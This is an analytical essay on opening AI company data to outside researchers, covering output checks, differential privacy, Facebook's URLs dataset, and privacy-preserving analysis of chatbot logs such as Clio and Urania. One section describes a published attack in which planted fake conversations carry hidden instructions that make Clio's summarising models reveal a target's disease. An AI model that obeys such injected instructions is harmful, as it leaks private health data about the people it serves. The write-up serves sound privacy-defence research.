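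An evaluation with 10,000 questions would produce less than 0.1% as many exchanges as those 16 million, so the fear of distillation is a weak reason to withhold a model's final answers from an evaluator. Withholding its written reasoning is easier to defend. According to 许's Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a 2026 operation that extracted protected reasoning just by manipulating exchanges with the model.

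Companies have responded by restricting access to the reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Anthropic also tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programs, which fraudsters often used to gain access. Honest researchers therefore face more obstacles.

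Evaluators often need a model's reasoning, for example to see whether the model recognised that it was being tested. A grading program could read the reasoning inside the enclave and return a label for each answer, plus a small random sample of full texts so that people can check the labels.

### Rules for data about people

Health services and statistics offices let researchers analyse confidential records in trusted research environments, secure computer systems that the records don't leave. Many follow a framework called the Five Safes, which covers the data, the project, the people, the setting and the outputs. Output checks are only the last of these safeguards. A company that lets unvetted researchers run any project they like relies much more on its output checks than a hospital does.

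*A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO, a free set of programs that applies the usual rules. Each environment can change the default limits.

| What SACRO tests | Default limit | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| People behind each number in a table | At least 10 | Picking out someone in a small group |
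| Share of a total that comes from the two largest contributors | Less than 90% | One of them working out the other's figure |
| Sum of the smaller contributions, compared with the largest | At least 10% | A close estimate of the largest |
| Observations minus fitted quantities in a regression | At least 10 | An equation that simply reproduces the records |

The dominance rules in the middle two rows catch cases that a minimum count misses. Suppose 12 hospitals sent a chatbot 990,000 messages in total. One sent 900,000, another 80,000 and the rest 1,000 each. The total passes the minimum of ten contributors, but the second-largest hospital can subtract its own messages and estimate the largest hospital's use at 910,000, which is only 1% too high. The total fails both dominance rules, since the two largest hospitals account for 99% of it.

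To use SACRO, a researcher types "acro" in front of an ordinary analysis command in Python, and R and Stata have similar commands. The program produces the usual table, marks the cells that fail its tests and explains why. The researcher can hide those cells or request an exception and give evidence for it. A human checker then sees the results, the failed tests and the reasons together. The checker still decides whether to release the output, because a pass means only that it has met a minimum standard.

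DataSHIELD, another set of tools, needs no human checker because it allows only a limited set of commands. That saves time, but Preen and colleagues point out that some of its rules differ from standard practice. For example, it allows minimum and maximum values, which often belong to a single person.

### Two permitted tables that expose one person

Imagine that an AI company releases two tables about its users in a small town.

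| Users | Asked about gambling debts | Did not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 and over | 24 | 131 | 155 |
| Aged 18 to 79 | 23 | 131 | 154 |

Every number is above ten, so both tables pass the minimum count. But subtracting one from the other shows that the town has exactly one user aged 80 or over, who asked about gambling debts. A neighbour might easily know who this is.

SACRO doesn't check for this because, as Preen and colleagues explain, the rules for comparing outputs are often unclear, and the program assesses each output as the researcher produces it, without earlier outputs to compare it with. The human checker has to find the earlier table, which may have gone to a different researcher months before.

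Fixing the age bands in advance prevents this particular leak, because every table then uses the same groups. Software can also search the log for earlier tables whose groups differ from the new table's by fewer than ten people. Rounding counts to the nearest five is less reliable. It hides the difference between 24 and 23, which both become 25, but not the difference between 23 and 22, which become 25 and 20. Anyone who knows the groups differ by one person could then work out that this person asked. Random noise, as in differential privacy, gives more dependable protection.

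Hiding a table cell doesn't help if the reader can recover its value by subtracting the other cells from the total. One of SACRO's table commands prevents this by deleting the records in hidden cells before calculating the totals, but the totals then no longer cover everyone.

### Trained models as results

Researchers sometimes want to take away a model trained on the confidential data, such as a classifier that recognises conversations about self-harm. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) points out that the checks in these environments were designed for tables and graphs that a person can read. Nobody can look through a million weights and tell whether they contain a private message. Some simple models store training records outright.

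*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes software that attacks a trained model before release to see what it reveals about its training data. One common attack compares the model's confidence on records it trained on with its confidence on similar records it has never seen. If an attacker can tell the two apart, the model reveals who was in the data. A model that withstands these attacks may still reveal data under a better one, so it is safer to leave the model on the server and let others send it test cases. But refusing every export prevents other scientists from reproducing the results.

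### What the checks cost researchers

Checking results takes skilled staff, and Preen and colleagues quote a warning that a shortage of them is keeping trusted research environments from growing. A researcher who needs ten rounds of results may have to wait for ten reviews. Automatic tests help most with routine tables, which gives reviewers more time for unusual ones.

Some checks restrict negative findings the most. SACRO treats zeros as disclosive by default, because a zero reveals something about everybody in the group. A researcher who found that no user under 18 had received instructions for self-harm would therefore have to ask for an exception to report it.

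Rules made to protect people can also do damage when an owner applies them to a model's mistakes. If a model gives seven dangerous answers to 10,000 invented questions, the count is below the usual minimum of ten, but there is no one whose privacy needs protecting. An owner who enforced the minimum could block every failure rate below 0.1%, which might include the most serious failures. The agreement should say that minimum counts apply to people and not to test questions.

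### Keeping an owner from using checks to censor

An owner who sees the real result before approving its release, as in PySyft's usual workflow, can hold back an embarrassing number by calling it a trade secret. Most of that opportunity disappears if the owner approves the code and the form of the result beforehand, and the software then sends any result that passes the agreed tests to both sides at the same time. This works well for scores and counts. Results that need human judgment should go to an outside checker whom the owner can't dismiss for an unwelcome decision.

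The checker should have a deadline, perhaps five working days. If the checker misses it, the case should pass to a second checker. The result shouldn't be released automatically, because nobody can recall personal data once it is out. A checker who refuses a result should name the rule it failed, and the rules should not allow refusal on the grounds that a result would damage the owner's reputation. Researchers should be free to publish the fact that a result was withheld.

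An outside checker may know too little about the model to recognise a leak. A statistician could approve a table of logits without realising that its rank reveals the model's width. The owner's engineers should therefore be able to explain their concerns to the checker in writing, with a copy to the researcher, but they should not have a vote on whether the results are released.

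## Publishing statistics with differential privacy

Output checks can miss a secret that someone could work out by combining many results. Differential privacy limits this leak by adding random noise to published numbers and capping how much they can together reveal about any one person.

### Why removing names and rounding counts fail

Suppose a company publishes counts about 1,000 users, without names and rounded to the nearest five. It wants to keep secret which users asked about gambling debts. A neighbour who knows everyone's age, street and job can work out who is in each group the company counts.

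In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that enough counts of this kind reveal nearly everyone's secret. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* explains that the attacker needs only approximate counts of people who have both a known property and the secret one.

Rounding to the nearest five changes a count by at most 2. Suppose the neighbour has the published count for every possible group of users and finds a list of guesses that fits them all to within 2. One of these groups is the users who did ask about debts but whom the list marks as not asking. The list gives this group a count of 0, so the published count is at most 2 and the true count at most 4. The list therefore misses at most 4 users who asked. By the same reasoning, it wrongly marks at most 4 users as asking, so it is right about at least 992 of the 1,000.

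Nobody could publish counts for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that counts for random groups are enough, and that a computer can find the list quickly from them if the errors are well below √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 users. Each random group has hundreds of members, so a minimum count of ten wouldn't block any of them.

*Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes a successful attack of this kind on Diffix, a commercial system that adds noise to its answers. Diffix adds more noise for every condition in a query, so an attacker can't select a random group by listing its members. The researchers instead selected groups with a formula based on customers' ID numbers, which needed only a few conditions.

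### The definition

An owner who answers unlimited questions accurately will therefore give secrets away. Differential privacy measures how much each answer gives away, so the owner can decide when to stop. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, define it like this:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the procedure that turns data into published results. D and D′ are any two datasets that differ only in one user's records, and S is any set of possible results. In words, adding or removing one user can't make any result much more or much less likely.

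Epsilon (ε) limits how much one user's data can change the probability of a result. If δ is zero, the data can multiply that probability by at most 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5. Suppose the neighbour knows everyone else's secrets and thinks there is a 10% chance that you are in the gambling count. If ε is 1, the published count can raise that estimate to at most 23%.

Differential privacy limits only what a published result reveals because your data was included. If the counts show that most people in your town asked an AI service about gambling debts, a neighbour may suspect that you did too, even if you never used it.

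### How much noise to add

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one user's data can change a result. If each user has at most one conversation in the data, a count of conversations has a sensitivity of 1.

The usual noise for a single count comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. The probability density of noise x is

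p(x) = (1/2b) · e^(−|x|/b), with b = Δ/ε

Adding or removing a user shifts the curve by at most Δ, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε. The definition therefore holds with δ = 0. The standard deviation of this noise is √2 · b.

Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, whose tails fall off faster than those of Laplace noise. For very unlikely results, the ratio can therefore exceed e^ε, and δ allows for this. δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of users, because a procedure that published each user's full record with probability δ would also satisfy the formula.

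Each additional answer weakens the privacy protection. If the company answered the same question 10,000 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and remove nearly all the noise. Under the simplest accounting rule, the epsilons of the answers add up, so the company sets a total, called the privacy budget, and divides it among the answers.

### A worked example

An AI company wants to publish how many conversations concern certain topics, with a total ε of 1. The table shows the typical size of the noise, both as a number of conversations and as a share of the true count.

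| What the company publishes | Standard deviation of the noise | Common topic (200,000 conversations) | Rare topic (300 conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count, one conversation per user | 1.4 | Under 0.001% | 0.5% |
| One count, up to 20 conversations per user | 28 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 50 counts, up to 20 conversations per user, simple addition | 1,414 | 0.7% | 471% |
| The same 50 counts, Gaussian noise and better accounting | 757 | 0.4% | 252% |
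| 50 counts, up to 20 conversations per user, each under one topic only | 28 | 0.01% | 9% |

If the ε values are simply added up, each of the 50 counts gets an ε of 0.02, so b is 20/0.02, or 1,000. The count for the common topic is still accurate to within a percent or two. The count for the rare topic is useless, and the published figure would be below zero more than a third of the time.

Better accounting helps because the worst case for all 50 counts at once is very unlikely. A variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy measures the loss with a number ρ. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ costs ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) per count, and the costs add up. The total then converts back by the formula

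ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

If δ is one in a million, an ε of 1 allows a total ρ of about 0.0175, which gives a σ of 757 for each count. The noise now grows with the square root of the number of counts. For 5,000 counts, σ would be about 7,600, compared with a standard deviation of 141,000 for Laplace noise. But Laplace noise is smaller when there are fewer than about 14 counts.

The biggest improvement comes from accounting for how the tables are structured. The simple calculation assumes that all 20 of a user's conversations might appear in every count. If the company files each conversation under a single topic, those 20 conversations can change the 50 counts by at most 20 in total. One user's effect on the whole table is then no larger than on a single count, so each count needs no more noise than if it were published alone.

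### The choices, in order

1. **Choose whom to protect.** The privacy unit is whatever D and D′ differ by. It could be everything a user ever did, one day of a user's activity, or a single action.
2. **Limit what each person contributes.** A low limit means less noise but discards data from heavy users. If 40 people held all 300 conversations on the rare topic, a limit of one each would reduce the count to 40 or fewer. It may be better to count users instead.
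3. **Choose the tables.** Fix the categories without looking at private data, since a category named after a rare disease could expose someone by existing. Leave out tables that nobody needs.
4. **Divide the budget.** Give more of it to the small groups that matter most, and keep some for corrections and later questions.
5. **Report the uncertainty.** Publish the size of the noise next to the results, which doesn't weaken the protection. Leave negative counts as they are, because Kifer and colleagues warn that changing them to zero biases estimates.

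### The Facebook URLs dataset

The Facebook URLs dataset, also known as Condor, shows how these choices affect outside researchers. Facebook released it in January 2020 with Social Science One, a body that approved researchers without the company's involvement. Researchers could use the data to study how people saw and shared links, including links to false news.

King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected to make the dataset available in two months, but it took twenty. They thought it would be enough to combine the data for each link, vet the researchers and monitor their analyses. Facebook, which had been fined five billion dollars over an earlier privacy scandal, read the law more strictly. King and Persily accepted differential privacy as "a technological solution to a political problem". An earlier plan relied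 on k-anonymity, which makes each record look the same as at least k − 1 others, but Kifer and colleagues report that privacy experts objected that its guarantees were weak.

The first version of the dataset had 38 million links and more than 10 trillion numbers. Messing (2020), who led the Facebook team, writes in *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* that it covered what users saw as well as what they did. Each row gives the number of users of a certain country, age group and gender who viewed, clicked on or shared one link in one month. Rows for American users also give their political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the pages they followed. OpenDP later described the dataset as having 17 trillion values from 46 countries. Researchers analyse it on a platform that Meta, Facebook's parent company, provides.

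The privacy unit is one action, such as one user sharing one link. Kifer and colleagues, several of whom Facebook paid as advisers, call this a compromise and say that protecting whole users would be much better. The available software assumed one row per user and couldn't handle so much data. Facebook set the noise so that most users would still get protection for everything they did, though the most active users get weaker protection. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* gives an ε of 0.41 for 99% of users within each type of action, and 1.69 for 96.6% of users across all types.

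### What the noise did to the research

Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021), in *Cracking Open the News Feed*, give the standard deviation of the noise in each row as 14 for shares and 2,228 for views. The noise in different rows is independent, so the 95% interval for a sum of r rows is

published sum ± 1.96 · σ · √r

The sum of a million rows has an uncertainty of about 27,000 shares, which is small if the total is in the tens of millions. Guess and colleagues found that low-credibility sites received about 15% of shares and 11% of views of American news links in 2018. The error bars in most of their charts are barely visible.

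Single links are much harder to study. According to Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*, the total for one link can combine 651 rows, one for each combination of 3 genders, 7 age groups and 31 months. The noise in its total number of shares then has a standard deviation of 357, while links could enter the dataset with only about 100 public shares. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, found that links to popular news sites get about 70% of their activity in the first two months. Using only those months would cut the standard deviation to about 91.

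Cody Buntain, who studied the dataset, says in *Cracking the Privacy Code* (Robinson, 2023) that noise may overwhelm the signal for the vast majority of it. The data worked well for popular websites. *Measuring the Ideology of Audiences for Web Links and Domains* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2023) estimated the politics of each site's audience, and its scores correlated above 0.87 with earlier measures. King and Persily compare using the dataset to having a large sample instead of everyone's data. That comparison is fair for large totals but too generous for individual links.

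Noise also distorts comparisons, even when it averages out to zero. Suppose a researcher uses the number of shares to predict something else. In a simple regression with one noisy predictor, the slope shrinks to

true slope × V/(V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true number of shares between rows. If the true numbers vary as much as the noise does, the researcher finds only half the real effect. More data won't fix this. With several noisy predictors, part of one variable's effect can shift to another, so an effect can look too large or even change sign.

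*Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) showed how to correct these errors. Because Facebook published σ, researchers can calculate how much the noise has shrunk or distorted an estimate and reverse the effect. For linear regression, the method gives approximately unbiased results, with larger standard errors than the original data would give. Nonlinear analyses needed further work. Evans and King released free software for the method in R, which Facebook adapted for Python.

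### Two errors that the noise didn't cause

Facebook left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares, because a rarely shared link might lead to somebody's private photo album. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note*, checked how this affected the results by comparing the dataset with records that Nielsen, a market research company, collected from a representative panel of American computer users. The panel's records had no noise and no cut-off.

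| Data for December 2018 | Share of clicks going to fake-news sites |
|---|---|
| Nielsen panel, all links | 2.5% |
| Nielsen panel, only links that are also in Facebook's dataset | 7% |
| Facebook's dataset, as first released | 10% |
| Facebook's dataset, corrected | 7% |

The cut-off inflated the share of fake news because people post such links publicly more often than other links. Facebook's dataset contained 84% of the fake-news links in the panel sample but only 23% of the non-news links. Allen and colleagues suggest dropping the cut-off and relying on noise, or naming only the website for rarely shared links. The second option seems better, because noise in the counts doesn't hide a private web address.

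The other error was made by Facebook, which admitted in September 2021 that it had left out about half of its American users. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that the data covered only people who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. When Guess and colleagues repeated their study with corrected data, they found that the faulty version had included 77.3% of shares of news links and 59.1% of views. Their main patterns held, but many figures changed slightly.

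The missing users explain the drop from 10% to 7% in the table. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Addendum to: Research note* that the cut-off still made fake news look about three times as common as it was, down from four times when the users were missing. The cut-off therefore accounts for roughly 4.5 percentage points of the original 7.5-point excess, and the missing users for 3. The noise had almost no effect on totals this large.

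The noise and the rules that came with it did make the mistake harder to notice. Researchers had learned to expect impossible numbers, such as negative view counts, so a strange figure didn't necessarily mean something was wrong. Meta turned down many requests for summary statistics because each would use some of the privacy budget, and it discouraged comparisons with outside data. Fraxanet and colleagues note that the dataset doesn't include the number of users it covers. In The Washington Post's *Facebook admits it bungled data it shared with social scientists* (2021), Buntain said richer data would have let researchers find the error sooner through routine checks.

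Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook published in August 2021, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data*. Allen and colleagues had already published a sign of the error in July. Their imitation of the cut-off produced 7%, but Facebook's data gave 10%. A noisy count of the American users in the dataset would have exposed the omission with almost no loss of privacy. Every release should include such totals, and an outsider should compare them with the company's other figures.

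### Checking a claim of differential privacy

In March 2025, NIST published its final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines cover claims about differential privacy, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to identify a person in a database. They arrange the things to check in a pyramid and describe common mistakes, called privacy hazards. Epsilon and the privacy unit are at the top of the pyramid, but they mean little if the software is faulty or too many people can read the original data.

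An evaluator should start by asking for both epsilon and the privacy unit, because neither means much without the other. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* records very different combinations of the two.

| Release | Privacy unit | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's map of American broadband use | One user | 0.2 |
| Wikimedia's page views | One user's activity in one day | 0.72 |
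| Google's reports on movement during the pandemic | One user's activity in one day | 2.64 |
| LinkedIn's query service for marketers | One user, per month and per analyst | 34.9 |

The evaluator should also redo the arithmetic. The energy company OhmConnect shared customers' electricity data after drawing a random sample of about 12.4% of them. Sampling improves privacy because an attacker doesn't know who is in the sample. A technical paper on the project reported an ε of 0.843, which is the original ε of 6.8 multiplied by the sampling rate. The correct formula is ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)), which gives 4.72. One person's data could therefore make a result up to 112 times as likely, rather than the 2.3 times implied by the reported figure.

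The stated privacy budget may not cover every step. For example, Facebook used noisy counts to decide which links to include but didn't report the resulting privacy loss. The code may also have flaws. Computers can store only certain decimal numbers, so the last digits of a noisy result can reveal the true one. Kifer and colleagues recommend testing but stress that tests can only reveal a violation. Confidence that the software is private has to come from a mathematical proof and a code review.

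An evaluator can apply these checks to an ongoing release from the Wikimedia Foundation, which publishes how many people in each country visited each Wikipedia page each day. Since February 2023 the protection has covered everything a user does in a day, with an ε of 0.72 and a δ of one in 100,000. But someone with an illness may read about it every day for a month, and adding up the daily ε values gives 21.6 over 30 days. The list gives the daily privacy loss as a ρ of 0.015, which the conversion formula turns into an ε of about 5 over the same period.

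## Opening conversation logs to outside research

Facebook's tables counted how many people shared a link, but logs of conversations with an AI model contain what people wrote, often about their health, work or family. This makes the logs more informative and much harder to release safely.

Researchers use conversation logs to study misuse spread over many accounts. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report that Anthropic's staff found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed. Researchers also study dependence. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable people. Logs also show problems in ordinary use. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looked for failures that users didn't notice, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) studied when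 users question or dispute an answer.

An owner can delete the column of names from a table, but identifying details can appear anywhere in a conversation. A message that mentions a job, a village and an unusual illness may identify its writer without a name. The cases researchers most want to study are also often rare. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a serious kind of misuse, a sample of 250,000 will contain about two or three, and a rule that hides groups of fewer than 50 conversations will hide all of them.

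### Publishing the conversations themselves

WildChat is a public dataset of conversations with ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) explains that WildChat's makers offered free access to the chatbot to people who agreed to have their conversations collected. The largest version, WildChat-4.8M, covers April 2023 to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from public websites where people try out and compare models. Anyone who obtains these datasets can read the conversations and investigate any question about them without a company's approval.

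WildChat's makers removed the personal information they detected, but some remained. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that several sensitive chats have since been removed from the dataset. One of the real medical chats it reproduces gives the first name, age and symptoms of a child who, unlike the person typing, had not agreed to publication.

WildChat also includes each user's country and state, and a hash of their internet address, which lets researchers link conversations that probably come from one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used these hashes to follow users over time across 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. But if one message reveals who wrote it, an attacker can use the hash to find that person's other conversations.

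The people in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M aren't typical users. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and many attempts to test a model's limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excluded WildChat data from September 2024 onward from its main analysis because so many of the later prompts were automated and nearly identical.

Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a company recruited and paid 2,626 Americans, who donated over 1.1 million prompts they had sent to ChatGPT and Gemini. Donated histories probably come closer to everyday use. But donors choose what to share, and someone ashamed of relying on a companion chatbot may hold back the conversations that matter most. *When Chatbots Accommodate* could use only 145 of its 553 donated transcripts.

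### Letting a model write the summaries

Anthropic's Clio lets staff study conversations without reading them. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model then writes a title and a short summary for each group, and another check removes summaries that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

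Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. But Clio does not mathematically guarantee privacy. Tamkin and colleagues say such a guarantee is difficult to apply to free text, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection and on testing.

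Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio. They assumed an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease.

1. The attacker writes a fake conversation containing the known details, along with hidden instructions to the models that will summarise it.
2. If Clio's minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies.
3. If the target's conversation joins the fake ones, the group reaches 50 and survives. Otherwise Clio drops it.
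4. The hidden instructions make the summary name the disease, and the attacker reads it in the published results.

The minimum size, which is supposed to protect the target, here tells the attacker that the target is in the group.

The researchers mixed 100 invented medical conversations into samples of 1,000 from WildChat. An attacker guessing from the known details alone named the right disease 22% of the time. With Clio's summaries and a model to interpret them, the attacker was right 39% of the time when Clio ran on Claude models and 81% when it ran on Qwen models. An attacker who answered only when a summary named a disease did so for 17 of the 100 targets with Claude, and all 17 answers were correct.

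The attack exposed 163 diseases this way across four families of models, and Clio's automatic privacy check flagged none of the summaries. It gave more than half of them its best privacy score, partly because they contained no names.

The attack succeeds less often on larger samples. With Claude, an attacker who knew five symptoms got a definite answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Peter Kairouz, one of the three authors, also worked on Urania, Google's alternative to Clio, but the attack's success rates don't depend on how Clio compares with Urania.

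Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) notes that an outsider learns the sampling period only after a study ends, and that planted conversations must be picked in random sampling and pass both automatic and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers involved in a study, or their acquaintances, may know its design in advance, and that criminals reportedly send AI services huge numbers of automated conversations.

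Sampling seems to be Anthropic's best defence. If a study draws one conversation in 1,000, an attacker can compensate by planting 49,000 copies instead of 49, but can't get the target's own conversation into the sample. An attack on a chosen person would then fail at least 999 times in 1,000. This protection is weaker for people who talk to the model every day, and it would disappear if a company analysed all its traffic.

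### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, use Clio (now called Anthropic Insights) to study their own questions. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes this as probably the first time outsiders have run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

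The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. They tested and revised the questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then approved the questions, and its staff ran them on the real data. The researchers received only the categories and the number of conversations in each.

Anthropic's contracts let it intervene to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out information that could help people break its rules, and to ensure accuracy. The researchers could publish results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic staff read every group description before release. They altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the descriptions, mostly ones that explained how users had got around safeguards, and told the researchers why, but Anthropic made the final decision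 on what to share. It dropped all of Oxford's results for one question because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

Stanford's group found that people handed Claude consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves. The finding depends on what Claude classified as consequential, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check. Some questions that had worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's data because people use the two services differently.

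Anthropic's own guidance is a good reason to be cautious about all results of this kind. If Claude is asked to name a problem in each conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic had measured Clio's accuracy on topics, but not on judgments about users' emotions or the model's behaviour. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and warns against using the descriptions as evidence of how often harm occurs.

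Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London the finished results, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits for a privacy audit. The team couldn't identify any user, though it linked one group to a popular open-source program. The audit is reassuring about the data that Anthropic released, but it provides little evidence about the attack described above, because the auditors worked only from the finished results and didn't plant conversations beforehand.

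The partnerships began in February and Anthropic published the first results in August. The company says the work was slow and took a lot of staff time, and it hasn't decided how far to expand it.

### Adding noise to the groups

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds differential privacy to this process. Software forms the groups using a noisy calculation and adds noise to their sizes. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts for each group. Another model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone. It never receives the conversations, so instructions hidden in them can't make it repeat their text.

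The developers compared Urania's summaries of LMSYS-Chat-1M with those of a simplified copy of Clio. The table gives the share of the copy's topics that Urania also found. Each total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons used to place the groups, measure them, choose the keyword list and count the keywords.

| Developers' name for the setting | Total epsilon | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
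| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting lets one conversation make a result up to 148 times as likely, and it loses most of the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Summaries also became vaguer. For example, Urania used the label "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology" for a conversation in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. A model acting as judge rated Urania's summaries higher in 62–70% of comparisons, but this is weak evidence that they are better, because it gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5.

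Liu and colleagues also tested whether someone could tell from the summaries that a particular medical conversation was in the data. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. With 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be chance. CLIOPATRA is a better test. When Clio ran on Claude, the cautious attacker's answers were always right, but only 48% were right against Urania with an epsilon of 25. At an epsilon of 50 this rose to 65%, and to 100% with Qwen.

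Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. It reports about 800 groups and a total epsilon of at most 0.04, so one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 4%.

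Random sampling helps explain how epsilon can be so small. If the study drew 1% of all conversations, for example, a calculation with an epsilon of 1.6 would be enough to bring the study's epsilon down to 0.04. That limit protects a single conversation, so for someone with 50 conversations the limit is an epsilon of 2, which allows their data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 7.4.

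Users asked for people in the picture in nearly 80% of the social and viral conversations. But the researchers kept only the recreational groups that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs, so their data can't reveal a harmful new use in that category. The researchers all work at Google, and outsiders could not add questions.

### Classifying messages inside an enclave

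Urania limits what the published results reveal, but Google's staff still hold the conversations. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes another Google system, called provably private insights, which also keeps the raw data from the company. Google uses it for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones.

If users have opted in, their phones encrypt some transcripts and attach a list of the programs allowed to process them. A key service inside an enclave releases the decryption key only to those programs. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, then reads each transcript in an enclave and answers a question about it, such as whether the transcript is of a business meeting or a reminder. The system adds up the answers, and Google receives only noisy totals. Outsiders can inspect the published code and use attestation to check that the enclaves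 run it.

The analyst can change the question freely because the noise protects users whatever the model looks for. Even a question written to single out one person would produce only a noisy count. However, each upload can contribute to only a limited number of results, so an analyst with a follow-up question may have to wait for new data.

Lagzdin and Ramage report an epsilon of 1 for each user. The technical paper on the system, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), defines the guarantee for each upload instead. The two guarantees match only if a phone uploads once in the period covered, and Cheu and colleagues warn that anyone who wants protection per user must schedule uploads carefully. They also say that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through timing, memory access or the length of encrypted data. The system runs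 on AMD's SEV-SNP, which researchers have broken both with cheap hardware and with software alone.

This system, too, leaves out rare subjects, because it has to hide any label that only one person's data produced. A slide by Tandon (2026) illustrates which labels the system can release and which it must hold back, using reminders, business meetings and an alien encounter as examples of what a model might find in transcripts.

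An analyst who knows what to look for can do better by choosing a category in advance and counting matches across many conversations. Suppose 50 conversations out of 5 million involve a certain kind of misuse, each from a different user. With an epsilon of 1, the noise added to the count has a standard deviation of only 1.4. The model's classification errors can distort the count much more. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, the count will be about 5,050 instead of 50.

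Someone has to read flagged conversations to find this out. If reviewers bound by confidentiality read a random 1,000 of the 5,050, they would find about ten real cases and could estimate the total at 50, with a standard error of about 14. Reading them would break the promise that no human sees the data, so the company would have to ask users for permission first. Human review may still be the better choice for research on serious misuse, because an unchecked count could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

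### OpenAI's clean room

For its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI used software to remove personal details from messages and models to sort the messages into fixed categories. Nobody on the research team read the messages. To compare usage with people's jobs, the team used a data clean room, a secure environment that accepts only approved queries. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* says that queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

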